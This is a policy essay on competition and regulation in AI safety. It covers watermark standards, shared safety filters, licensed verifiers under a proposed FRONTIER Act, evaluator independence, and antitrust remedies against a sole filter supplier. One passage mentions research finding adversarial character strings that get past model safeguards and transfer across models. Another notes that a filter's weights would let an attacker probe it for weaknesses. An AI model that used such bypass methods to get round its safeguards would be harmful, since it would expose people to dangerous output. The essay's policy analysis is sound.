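Text watermarks are difficult to make interoperable. Google released the text version of SynthID, its watermarking tool, as open-source software in 2024, so other developers can use it without buying anything from Google. But two developers with separate keys still cannot detect each other's watermarks. If they publish their keys, anyone can check a text, but also forge a watermark or edit a text until the watermark disappears.

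The EU's voluntary code of practice tries to combine the methods. Its first draft, in December 2025, concluded that no single technique was sufficient. The second, in March 2026, proposed using signed metadata with a watermark and left fingerprinting and logging optional. Following the code does not give a presumption of conformity; according to the Commission's FAQ, only harmonised standards do.

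California's SB 942 covers images, video and audio from generative systems with more than a million monthly users. The provider must include a hidden disclosure in this content and offer a free tool that detects content from its own system. Other software must be able to call the tool, so a newspaper could build one program that sends a picture to every provider's detector without any provider revealing its detection key. This interface requirement is a good model for other safety layers whose inner workings must stay secret.

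A later California law, AB 853, requires large online platforms to detect provenance data from 2027, but only if the data follow widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. This wording favours C2PA, the best-known specification of that kind. A new format may have difficulty becoming widely adopted while platforms do not have to read it. An amendment could let a regulator extend the requirement to any format that passes a public test and has a free tool for reading it.

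China has gone further. Since September 2025 it has required providers to write a label in a specified format into a file's metadata. This is a design standard, but it creates no sole supplier because any programmer can add the label. The label is also easy to remove.

None of these rules has given one company control of compliance. C2PA's specification is free, Meta has released audio and video watermarks as open source, and other firms sell competing products. Neither Article 50 nor SB 942 names a product or a method. Control could still develop through patents or certificates. Digimarc, a watermarking company, holds hundreds of patents, so a standard that prescribed one watermark in detail would need a patent search first. A C2PA signature is useful only if the software that checks it trusts the certificate used to sign. Whoever decides which certificates to trust can exclude a developer,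 so a law that relies on C2PA should require published admission criteria and a right of appeal.

### What common standards cost

Standards take a long time to write. The quality management standard for the AI Act appeared more than three years after the Commission's request, and the October 2026 proposal aims to cut the average development time for European standards from six years to four. Leading AI models change several times in that period. Until a standard exists, large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to work out what the law requires, while small ones have to guess. A regulator can publish a short interim specification with an expiry date, but should limit it to tests and formats that are easy to replace.

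A committee that works by consensus also tends to set standards that all its members can already meet. The chair of JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer standards based on best practice to requirements that authorities can enforce. Such standards exclude few suppliers but may add little safety. A regulator can use the committee's standard for the interface and the test, and set the pass mark itself.

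The most serious risk of a single standard filter is that every product shares its flaws. Suppose five developers use different filters, each with a 5 percent chance of having a serious flaw in a given year. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all five filters have one in the same year is about one in three million. If all five developers use the same filter, the chance is 5 percent.

Diversity helps less against someone who wants instructions for a weapon and can try every model. With five independent filters, the chance that at least one has a hole is 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for the shared filter. A single excellent filter may be safer against determined attackers, while different filters limit the damage from accidents and failures that would otherwise hit every developer at once. Real filters are neither fully independent nor identical. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues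 found strings of characters that got past the safeguards of open models and often worked on other companies' commercial models.

To prevent AI-assisted biological weapons, a regulator could require every developer to meet the same high minimum level of protection and to share newly discovered ways around filters, while leaving each free to add a different filter. The standard would cover the test prompts, the format for reporting a weakness and the interface for installing a new filter, so that developers could replace a faulty one within days.

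## Keeping more than one verifier available

With a shared interface, a developer might replace a faulty filter within days. Replacing a verifier takes longer, because the new one must learn how the developer trains, tests and monitors its models before it can judge them.

A lone verifier could favour some developers over others even if its fees were low. Suppose four developers each need a review every six months, and the only verifier can complete six reviews a year. Two of the eight reviews will be late, and the verifier decides which developers have to wait. The legislature would have given one private body control over all the developers, when its aim was to stop a few large ones from judging their own models.

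### Competing private regulators

Governments can license several verifiers and let them compete. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the main versions of this approach. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, proposes "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, calls his version "private governance". The non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

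In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield said she would not leave verification to a government laboratory because nobody yet knows how to test a model well enough to call it safe. She expects a market for verification to attract the money and talent to find out. Fathom adds that competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for a new law.

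*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues that both versions have weaknesses. Under Hadfield's version, the government has to develop and run its own tests to check the verifiers' results, which duplicates their work. Ball's version protects developers from lawsuits if they join a certified private body. If the body loses its certificate because of one member's lapse, every member loses that protection, so developers have a reason to avoid lax bodies. But that incentive is weak in a body with only two or three members.

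Thomas would prefer a single industry body under government supervision, modelled on FINRA, which American stockbrokers must join. With only one verifier, developers could not shop for a lenient one. However, each developer would have a seat on the board that wrote the rules. Thomas argues that compliance costs hardly keep anyone out of a business where a model already costs billions. That addresses the fixed cost of the rules, but the board could still choose a test that suited its members' own safeguards, and newcomers would have to rely on the supervising agency to reject it.

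### From application to revocation

The FRONTIER Act would license competing verifiers. An applicant would first submit a plan, which under the U.S. House of Representatives text must cover its tests, its procedure for ordering and checking corrective action, its method of keeping up with new technology, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to approve the plan and find that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry. The bill leaves the details of independence to regulations, which must include rules on conflicts of interest and on reporting where a verifier's money comes from.

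A very large developer would choose its own verifier and give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to answer, and the verifier another seven to judge the answer. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

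The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the verifier's plan is materially misleading, if the verifier departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if it loses its independence. A verifier can also lose its licence for bad results or obsolete methods. These grounds are sensible, but an official would be tempted to overlook a sole verifier's faults. Revoking its licence would leave every very large developer without the verifier that the law requires, and section 5 of the bill gives developers no time to find another.

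American prosecutors faced a similar choice in 2005, when the accounting firm KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters. Only four firms could audit the largest companies, and an indictment might have put KPMG out of business, leaving three. KPMG paid $456 million and avoided a trial.

The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This probably helps small verifiers enter the market, since few could insure themselves against a disaster at a client. It also removes one of their main reasons to be careful, so deterring carelessness depends mostly on the threat of revocation.

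Very large developers would need a separate compliance audit as well:

| | Compliance audit | Verifier's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Who must buy it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Who may supply it | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Licensed verifiers |
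| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Start | One year after the law passes | One year after the first suitable licence |

The audit is less likely to produce a monopoly, because accounting and consulting firms could hire specialists without waiting for a licence. Its payment rule is also clearer, since a developer may pay its auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result. Section 5 has no such rule for verifiers, so the Under Secretary would have to add one.

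### How one licence starts the duty

The first suitable licence starts the one-year clock for every very large developer, even if that verifier has room for only one client.

Suppose the first licence is issued on April 1, 2028, when there are four very large developers. All four must have a verifier by April 1, 2029. If only one verifier is licensed and it can serve only one client, the other three developers would each face penalties of up to $1 million a day. A developer might pay the verifier almost $365 million a year to avoid those penalties.

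The first verifier can use the year to sign long contracts, although other applicants may well get licences during that time. A developer that has already spent months explaining its systems to one verifier will not want to start again with another. A slow licensing office would lengthen the first verifier's head start. The bill authorises no money for the Under Secretary's office, and the registration fee is not meant to pay for licensing.

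The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report each year on competition among verifiers, including their number and capacity. A drafter could make the start of the duty depend on that number. Even without an amendment, the Under Secretary could hold the first applications until several were ready, then issue the licences on the same day.

### Voluntary certificates in Connecticut and California

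Connecticut has already enacted a smaller scheme. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers for a multi-year pilot, and their certificates will help companies defend themselves in court but not fully protect them. California's SB 813, which Fathom supported, would have shielded developers from liability if they met an accredited private body's standards. AI Frontiers notes that the bill failed in 2026.

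A voluntary certificate limits what a sole verifier can charge. If the certificate would save a company $2 million a year in legal risk, the company will not pay more than that for it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the limit is what it would cost the company to be unable to comply. But developers can ignore a voluntary scheme, and those with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to.

Connecticut's limit of five is a maximum, so the state could still end up with one verifier. If five verifiers fill the places and three of them find few customers, a better sixth applicant has to wait. The department could free a place by withdrawing approval from any verifier that completes no assessments for a year.

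Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, an earlier proposal for a voluntary scheme, would let each state run its own process and recognise other states' results, as states do with driving licences. Mutual recognition would give a new verifier a larger market, but it would also let developers go to the most lenient state unless states recognised only verifiers that passed a common test.

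### Who could do the work

The supply of experienced evaluators is small. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and whether developers can control them, worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a single exercise, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees', according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

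A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The two developers' lists contain seven places but only six organisations, because METR is on both. Several of the six might have trouble showing that they are independent:

| Evaluator | Work announced in autumn 2026 | Possible objection to a licence |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Six staff at Anthropic; assessments at OpenAI | Social ties to developers' staff |
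| Apollo Research | Six staff at OpenAI for four months | Offers its own monitoring product |
| Transluce | Six-week pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies the computing power |
| Goodfire | Study of the inner workings of OpenAI's models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Accenture | Embedded evaluation at Anthropic | Anthropic pays it; it helps businesses deploy AI |
| SecureBio | Evaluation for Anthropic | Specialises in biological risk |

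Of these, Goodfire is the hardest to call independent. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire reportedly refused. A law should forbid developers to buy licensed verifiers, since a purchase could also leave a competitor without its verifier.

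A verifier that sells safeguards has a different conflict of interest. If Apollo Research found a developer's monitoring inadequate, it could recommend its own product, and the developer would still need Apollo's favourable opinion. The regulations could license such a verifier only if it did not assess any company that used its product or might be told to buy one.

METR's position shows how hard it is to be both expert and independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", partly because METR has too few staff. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Yet METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, concluding in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported its claim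 of very low risk. A commercial firm hoping to renew a contract with Anthropic might have softened that criticism.

Money probably limits supply less than the shortage of people with the skills, whom developers also want to hire. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile blog post, quotes a METR job advertisement with a salary of $402,048 to $578,583. At the middle of that range, six people would be paid about $2.9 million a year in total, a trivial sum for a developer that has spent $10 billion on AI.

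According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. The investment could train many new evaluators, but they would learn the work at a firm that depends partly on a developer for funding. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better.

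The need for security further limits the supply of verifiers, because a verifier holds secrets that rival developers and foreign governments want. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and had probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Strict security rules would impose a fixed cost that favours large verifiers, but if there were only one verifier, a single successful attack could expose every developer's secrets.

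### Access as a barrier to entry

Evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught failures such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator may therefore need staff inside each developer during training, and it cannot take on many more clients just by buying more computers.

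For now, developers decide which assessors get access and on what terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

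The published terms support some of the criticism. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and does not allow Transluce to publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. However, Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and it takes no payment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo also secured the right to explain the limits on its work.

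These pilots could decide who gets the first licences. An organisation that has spent four months inside OpenAI can write a much better plan than one that has only tested models from outside. If a developer admits only evaluators it finds agreeable, it helps choose its future verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a right of access, but not applicants. The regulator could let prospective applicants practise on a government-run model or work alongside a licensed verifier.

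### Competition that makes verifiers lenient

More verifiers would reduce prices and delays, but they could also weaken the reviews if developers choose and pay them. Suppose a verifier has k clients, each worth the same profit. One client threatens to leave unless the verifier accepts a weak safeguard. If the verifier refuses, it keeps k − 1 clients. If it agrees, it keeps all k, but there is a probability p that the regulator finds out and revokes its licence, which costs it every client. Refusing is more profitable only if

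p > 1/k

A 25 percent chance of discovery is just enough to deter a verifier with four clients from approving one it should refuse. If four verifiers have one client each, even a high chance of discovery is not enough, because a verifier that refuses loses its only client anyway. Splitting a small market among more verifiers can therefore weaken the threat of revocation.

Real verifiers have other sources of income and a reputation to protect, and many of their staff chose the work because they worry about AI. But the calculation matters for frontier AI because only a few developers are very large.

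The history of credit-rating agencies supports the concern. Companies that issue bonds pay these agencies to judge whether the bonds will be repaid. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to use ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. A new agency could hardly gain this status without customers, and had difficulty winning customers until it had the status. The SEC recognised three agencies at first and four more by the early 1990s, but mergers had reduced the total to three by 2000.

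In 2006, Congress replaced the recognition test for credit rating agencies with a registration procedure. An applicant normally needs three years' experience and statements from ten large investors that use its ratings. About ten agencies are now registered, but the same three still dominate the market. Opening a market does not quickly make it competitive if customers have already settled on a few suppliers.

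Having few credit rating agencies did not make them strict. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. More competition did not help either. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that where Fitch, the third agency, took more business from the two leaders, the leaders' ratings became more favourable to issuers and predicted defaults less well.

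A drafter can't prevent lenient verification by picking the right number of verifiers. Credit rating agencies' customers chose and paid them whether there were two serious competitors or three, and the same would be true of verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. Because catastrophes are much rarer than defaults, a lenient verifier could also go undetected for longer than a lenient rating agency.

### Would compulsory insurance work better?

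AI Frontiers would replace this arrangement with compulsory liability insurance for developers. Insurers would assess each developer's risk before setting a price, and an insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money when something went wrong. The insurer might hire a verifier, which would then be working for a client that wanted an accurate assessment.

Thomas doubts that insurers can cover the worst cases. The private insurers of American nuclear plants together offer a policy of only $500 million, which is less than the cover for a single airliner. Nuclear plants also still have a government regulator. Cyber insurers struggled for years to judge risks because the data was secret and quickly went out of date. They eventually improved their customers' security, but mostly by insisting on basic measures such as prompt software updates.

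The limit on cover also limits the insurer's financial interest in safety. In the earlier example of a model with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, an insurer that covers only the first $500 million expects to pay $5 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk saves the public $500 million a year and the insurer $2.5 million. If the safeguard costs the developer $6 million a year, the saving on its premium will not pay for it.

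Insurance could create another sole supplier. American nuclear insurers share risk through one pool, so a plant owner cannot get competing offers for basic liability cover. AI insurers might also pool catastrophic risk. Insurance looks more promising for smaller and more frequent harms, such as an AI agent sending payments to the wrong account, because insurers could learn from claims and several could afford to compete.

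### Provisions for a verifier scheme

Requiring a minimum number of licensed verifiers before the duty begins would prevent a single verifier from triggering it, but the regulator also has to check how much work those verifiers can handle. Three is a better minimum than two, since losing one would still leave a choice of two. The FRONTIER Act lets a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment, so three licensed verifiers might all rely on METR for the same difficult tests. Because the plan must name each subcontractor, the regulator could check for this before counting the three as independent.

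If the regulator assigned verifiers to developers, a verifier would no longer risk losing its client by being strict. Good evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran with factory pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories polluted less.

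The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of assignment alone is unknown. Smoke is also easier to measure again than the risk from an AI model. Still, the FRONTIER Act already includes one element of the experiment, because it lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. Ordering these assessments at random would raise the chance of catching a lenient verifier.

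A drawback of assigning verifiers is that they no longer compete on price, and the regulator must set the fee instead. If the fee is too low, good verifiers will leave. Verifiers can still compete on quality if the regulator gives more work to those whose findings hold up when someone else repeats the assessment.

Rotating verifiers gives a second verifier the chance to find what the first one missed. It also stops any verifier from keeping a client indefinitely, but each change loses some of the old verifier's knowledge. In financial auditing, American law requires the partner who leads a public company's audit to change every five years, while EU law generally requires listed companies to change the whole firm after ten. AI development moves faster, so a three-year term with a few months' overlap between verifiers might be reasonable, though it would work only if the other verifiers had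 spare staff.

A public verifier of last resort would protect developers when a private one closed or lost its licence. It would also make the threat of revoking a licence credible, because the regulator could punish a verifier without stopping its clients' work. The public body would need enough permanent staff to take over verification for at least one large developer at short notice. It should charge the same fee as private verifiers, or it might drive them out of the market.

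Recognising foreign verifiers would add capacity sooner than training new ones. A government might be unwilling to let a foreign organisation see secrets about powerful models, so it could limit recognition to verifiers from allied countries or to the less sensitive parts of an assessment. An American verifier could hire a foreign specialist for these less sensitive parts under the bill's subcontracting rule. If regulators also agreed on a common report format, one assessment could meet the requirements of several countries, and a new verifier would need fewer clients to cover its costs.

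The main provisions could read:

> (1) The duty to retain a verifier begins on a fixed date. The regulator may postpone it once, for up to a year, if fewer than three independent verifiers hold licences, or if the loss of the largest verifier would leave the others unable to serve every covered developer. (2) The regulator assigns each developer a verifier for three years and pays the verifier a published fee from a fund that all covered developers pay into. (3) If a verifier withdraws or loses its licence, its clients may continue to operate for 120 days while the regulator assigns a replacement, unless the regulator finds an imminent catastrophic risk. (4) If no licensed verifier has capacity, the public verifier must carry out the assessment.

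The fund in the second clause needs a fair formula for contributions. Equal contributions would burden the smallest covered developer most, while contributions in proportion to revenue would make the developer of a popular, well-protected model subsidize the developer of a risky one. Charging each developer for the hours its assessment takes would be fairer, provided the regulator sets the hourly rate and approves the amount of work.

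## Antitrust action against a sole supplier

Even a carefully drafted rule can leave only one approved supplier, for example if two merge or one loses its approval. Developers that depend on the remaining supplier may then turn to antitrust law.

Suppose that the strict screening rule is in force and A's filter is still the only one the regulator has approved. A also sells its own AI model. F, a smaller developer, competes with that model but may not sell its own without A's filter. F's chance of winning an antitrust case depends on what A does and where F sues:

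| What A does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to sell F the filter | Usually lawful, unless A ends a profitable arrangement to harm F | Can be unlawful, especially if A built the filter for others to use |
| Charges a very high price | Lawful | Can be unlawful, but hard to prove |
| Sells the filter only with another product | Can be unlawful | Can be unlawful |
| Gives F slower or older service | Usually lawful | Probably unlawful if A serves other developers properly |

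### Refusal to sell in the United States

Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it an offence to "monopolize" a market. F would have to show that A has monopoly power. If the safety rule accepts equivalent safeguards, A can answer that its filter competes with all of them. If the rule accepts only A's filter, the rule itself defines the market, and F can easily show monopoly power.

F would also have to show that A won or kept its power through anticompetitive conduct. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the US Supreme Court said that having a monopoly and charging monopoly prices is not in itself illegal. It reasoned that the chance to charge such prices, "at least for a short period", encourages companies to take risks and innovate. That reasoning is weaker under a mandate, because A keeps its monopoly until the regulator approves a competitor,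 however good the competing filters are.

American companies may generally choose their customers. The best-known exception comes from Aspen, Colorado, where the owner of three ski mountains and the owner of a fourth had sold a joint lift ticket for years. The larger company ended the arrangement and then refused to sell its rival tickets even at the retail price. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because giving up profitable sales suggested that it wanted to harm its rival in the long run.

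Verizon, the local telephone company in New York, won its case in the US Supreme Court because the facts differed from those in the Aspen case. A 1996 law required Verizon to share its network with competitors, who complained in late 1999 that it was leaving many of their orders unfilled. A law firm that bought its telephone service from one of them, AT&T, sued. But Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so its poor service did not show that it was sacrificing profit to harm anyone. It also did not sell the shared parts of its network to the public, whereas the Aspen company had refused to sell a rival the same tickets it sold to skiers.

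F would therefore have its best case if A had willingly sold it the filter for years, then refused to continue even at the price other customers pay. If A had always kept the filter for its own model, F would probably lose.

F might argue instead that the filter is an essential facility, meaning something competitors need and cannot reproduce. Some lower courts have accepted such arguments, but the US Supreme Court has never endorsed them. It has said that they serve no purpose where competitors can already get access, and it quoted a legal treatise under which such claims should fail if an agency has "effective power to compel sharing". Drafters could therefore weaken F's position by giving a safety regulator the power to order access but not the staff to use it, because A would gain a defence and F would still have no filter. F could reply that the power is not effective, but it would have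 to prove that in court.

*Deconstructing Trinko* (2024), a law-review article, criticises the Court for deferring too much to monopolists and for disparaging doctrines that courts had long accepted. Lower courts still have to follow the decision. Three of the nine justices would have rejected the claim on the narrower ground that any harm to the law firm derived from harm to AT&T. F can avoid that objection by suing in its own name, and could recover three times its losses if it won.

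### High prices and tied sales

A can also harm F through a price squeeze. Suppose A charges $10 for 1,000 answers from its model and F has to match that price. F spends $7 on 1,000 answers, not counting the filter. If the filter costs $1, F earns $2, but if A raises the filter's price to $4, F loses $1.

In linkLine (2009), a case about internet access, the US Supreme Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals need not leave them a profit margin, as long as its own retail price is not predatory. F would probably lose under that rule. It would have a better chance in the EU, where the Court of Justice held in TeliaSonera (2011) that squeezing a competitor's margin can be an abuse in itself. The usual test is whether a competitor as efficient as the dominant company could cover its costs. If A also spends $7 apart from the filter, it would lose money buying the filter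 for $4 and selling at $10, so it would have to justify the price.

EU law also forbids prices that are unfairly high in themselves, but authorities seldom bring such cases because they must first work out what a fair price would be. One case succeeded in 2021, when the drug maker Aspen agreed to cut its prices for six cancer medicines by an average of 73 percent after an investigation of almost four years. Old medicines have many comparable products, whereas a regulator would have nothing to compare with the only approved filter.

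F has a better chance in both places if A ties its products, for example by selling the filter only to developers that also buy its monitor for AI agents. American courts rule against a tie if the seller has market power over the product buyers need, forces them to take a separate product and affects a substantial amount of trade. A's monopoly on the filter would give it that market power. But in 2001 a federal appeals court held that judges must weigh the benefits against the harm when a company ties a program to platform software, as Microsoft had tied its browser to Windows. A could ask for the same treatment and argue that its filter and monitor catch more attacks together.

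In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) argues that antitrust scholarship recognizes only particular circumstances in which a company can extend its power from one market to another, and that most bundles save costs or work better for customers. He also notes that Nokia and BlackBerry quickly lost their lead in mobile phones. These are good reasons for caution about antitrust action in AI markets generally. But developers cannot replace A's filter as easily as people could switch to an iPhone, because they must wait for a regulator to approve the replacement.

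If F won, the court would have to control the price as well as the tie. In 2004 the European Commission made Microsoft offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft charged the same price for both versions, and hardly anyone bought the reduced one.

### Lobbying for the rule

F may believe that A got its monopoly by persuading the regulator to set a pass mark that only A could reach. In American law, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court decisions from the 1960s, shields such persuasion from antitrust liability. In Noerr, railway companies had run a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Court held that antitrust law does not govern political activity, even when its purpose is to damage a competitor.

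A company loses this protection if its petition is a sham, meaning it uses the process itself to harm a competitor and does not really want the result. In a 1993 case about a copyright suit, the US Supreme Court held that a lawsuit cannot be a sham unless it is objectively baseless. A wanted the strict pass mark and got it, so F could hardly call the campaign a sham. A company can also lose its protection by lying to an agency, which was the issue in the Unocal petrol case. Bribery is a crime, but in 1991 the Court refused to make an exception to the antitrust protection for conspiracies with officials.

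Private standards bodies are a different matter. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on whether to approve plastic as well as steel for conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies recruited 230 new members to vote against plastic and paid more than $100,000 to cover their fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The members rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390.

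Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but it still awarded damages of $3.8 million, which were then tripled. The US Supreme Court agreed that Allied had no immunity, because the association had no official authority and many of its members had a financial interest in the result. Allied had also organised the vote itself, rather than only persuading an independent body.

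A company that packed an AI standards committee with its own voters could face an antitrust claim even if it followed the committee's rules. It could still present accurate evidence to the committee and lobby the government directly.

The decision would give F only limited help. Indian Head recovered only the profits it lost because buyers and others in the market respected the code, not losses that followed from governments adopting it. Under a safety mandate, most of F's losses would come from the law. In 1994 a federal appeals court rejected a claim about a fire code that excluded a method of relining underground tanks, because the harm came from officials enforcing the code.

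EU law has no doctrine with this name. Ordinary lobbying is not normally an abuse of dominance, but misleading an authority can be. In 2012 the Court of Justice upheld a finding that the drug maker AstraZeneca had abused its dominance by giving patent offices misleading information to extend its protection.

### Refusal and poor service in the European Union

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The strictest test for a refusal to supply comes from Bronner (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable to that company's business. The newspaper lost because it could deliver by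 post or sell through shops. F has no such alternative unless it can build a filter that the regulator will approve.

If F wants a licence for A's intellectual property, it may also have to show that it plans to offer something new. That condition comes from IMS Health (2004), a case about a copyrighted map of 1,860 sales areas that drug companies in Germany treated as standard. In a 2007 case about Windows, the EU's General Court accepted that it was enough to show that Microsoft's refusal limited technical development. F would therefore do better to propose an improved filter than to ask to copy A's.

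A 2025 judgment made some of these cases easier. In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel asked Google to make Enel's JuicePass app work with Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. JuicePass finds and reserves charging stations for electric cars. Google refused. It first said it had no template for such apps, and later cited security and the resources needed to make one. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

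The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) that Google's refusal could be an abuse even though Enel could run its business without Android Auto and had continued to grow. Google had built the system for other companies to use, so admitting another app would not undermine its reason for investing. Google had to develop a template within a reasonable time, in return for appropriate payment, unless the template would compromise security or was technically impossible.

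F could rely on this judgment if A already sells the filter to other developers. A would reply that a filter is not a platform, and Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) says it is unclear how broadly the judgment applies. If A built the filter only for its own model, the Bronner test would still apply.

American and EU law differ most on poor service. Suppose A's filter takes 0.2 seconds to check an answer from A's own model and two seconds to check one from F's, and F gets every update six weeks late. In the United States, F's complaint would resemble the one that failed against Verizon. In the EU, a dominant company that lets others use its asset and later hinders some of them is probably breaking the law, according to *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues, 2025).

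A clause in the safety law that forced A to serve every developer would weaken F's antitrust claim in the United States, as the duty to share weakened the claim against Verizon. But it would strengthen the claim in the EU, because the Court of Justice held in Slovak Telekom (2021) that a competitor need not prove that a network is indispensable if the law already requires its owner to give access.

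### Whether the Digital Markets Act covers AI

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on large platforms without requiring proof of abuse. The European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for a particular service, and the company then has six months to comply. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers and 23 services, including Google Search and WhatsApp but no standalone AI service. The review, published in April, concluded that the law did not need revision but named AI and cloud computing as areas for particular focus.

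ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, points out that the Commission can designate an AI provider only if its product fits an existing category, such as search engines, browsers or virtual assistants. ChatGPT might fit one of these categories. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated it as a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). That law requires risk assessments and audits but does not require access for competitors.

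The Digital Markets Act (DMA) moved closer to AI on December 8, when the European Commission announced the first cloud gatekeepers, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the law's interoperability duty could extend to cloud services (Stanciuc, *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*, 2026).

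These designations might help F if A sold its filter as part of one of those cloud services. A filter sold separately to a dozen developers would probably fall outside the DMA, because the law is meant for services that connect many businesses with many users. The European Commission must review the law every three years, and the next review is due in 2029.

### When the supplier says access is dangerous

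A would probably object that access is unsafe. F's engineers could learn which requests the filter misses, and anyone who broke into F's systems could steal that knowledge. F might also install the filter badly and leave A to share the blame.

How serious this is depends on what F needs. If F only sends text to the filter and gets back a risk score, it learns little more than a persistent user could learn by sending requests to A's own model. If F needs the filter's weights or training examples, the danger is much greater, because an attacker could use them to search for weaknesses without A noticing.

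In the EU, A would have to prove its security objection. Clifford Chance notes that technical difficulty or a lack of resources can justify a delay but not a refusal. In the United States, A would only have to give a plausible legitimate reason, and F would then have to rebut it.

A court can also limit who gets access. In 2025 the federal judge in the Google search case ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which must meet security standards and accept audits. F could offer to accept similar conditions.

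Advocates of interoperability reply that openness can improve security. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* mentions their argument that outside experts can examine open standards. This is a good reason to publish the interface between a model and a filter, where experts can find mistakes. The argument applies poorly to the filter itself, because attackers would study it too.

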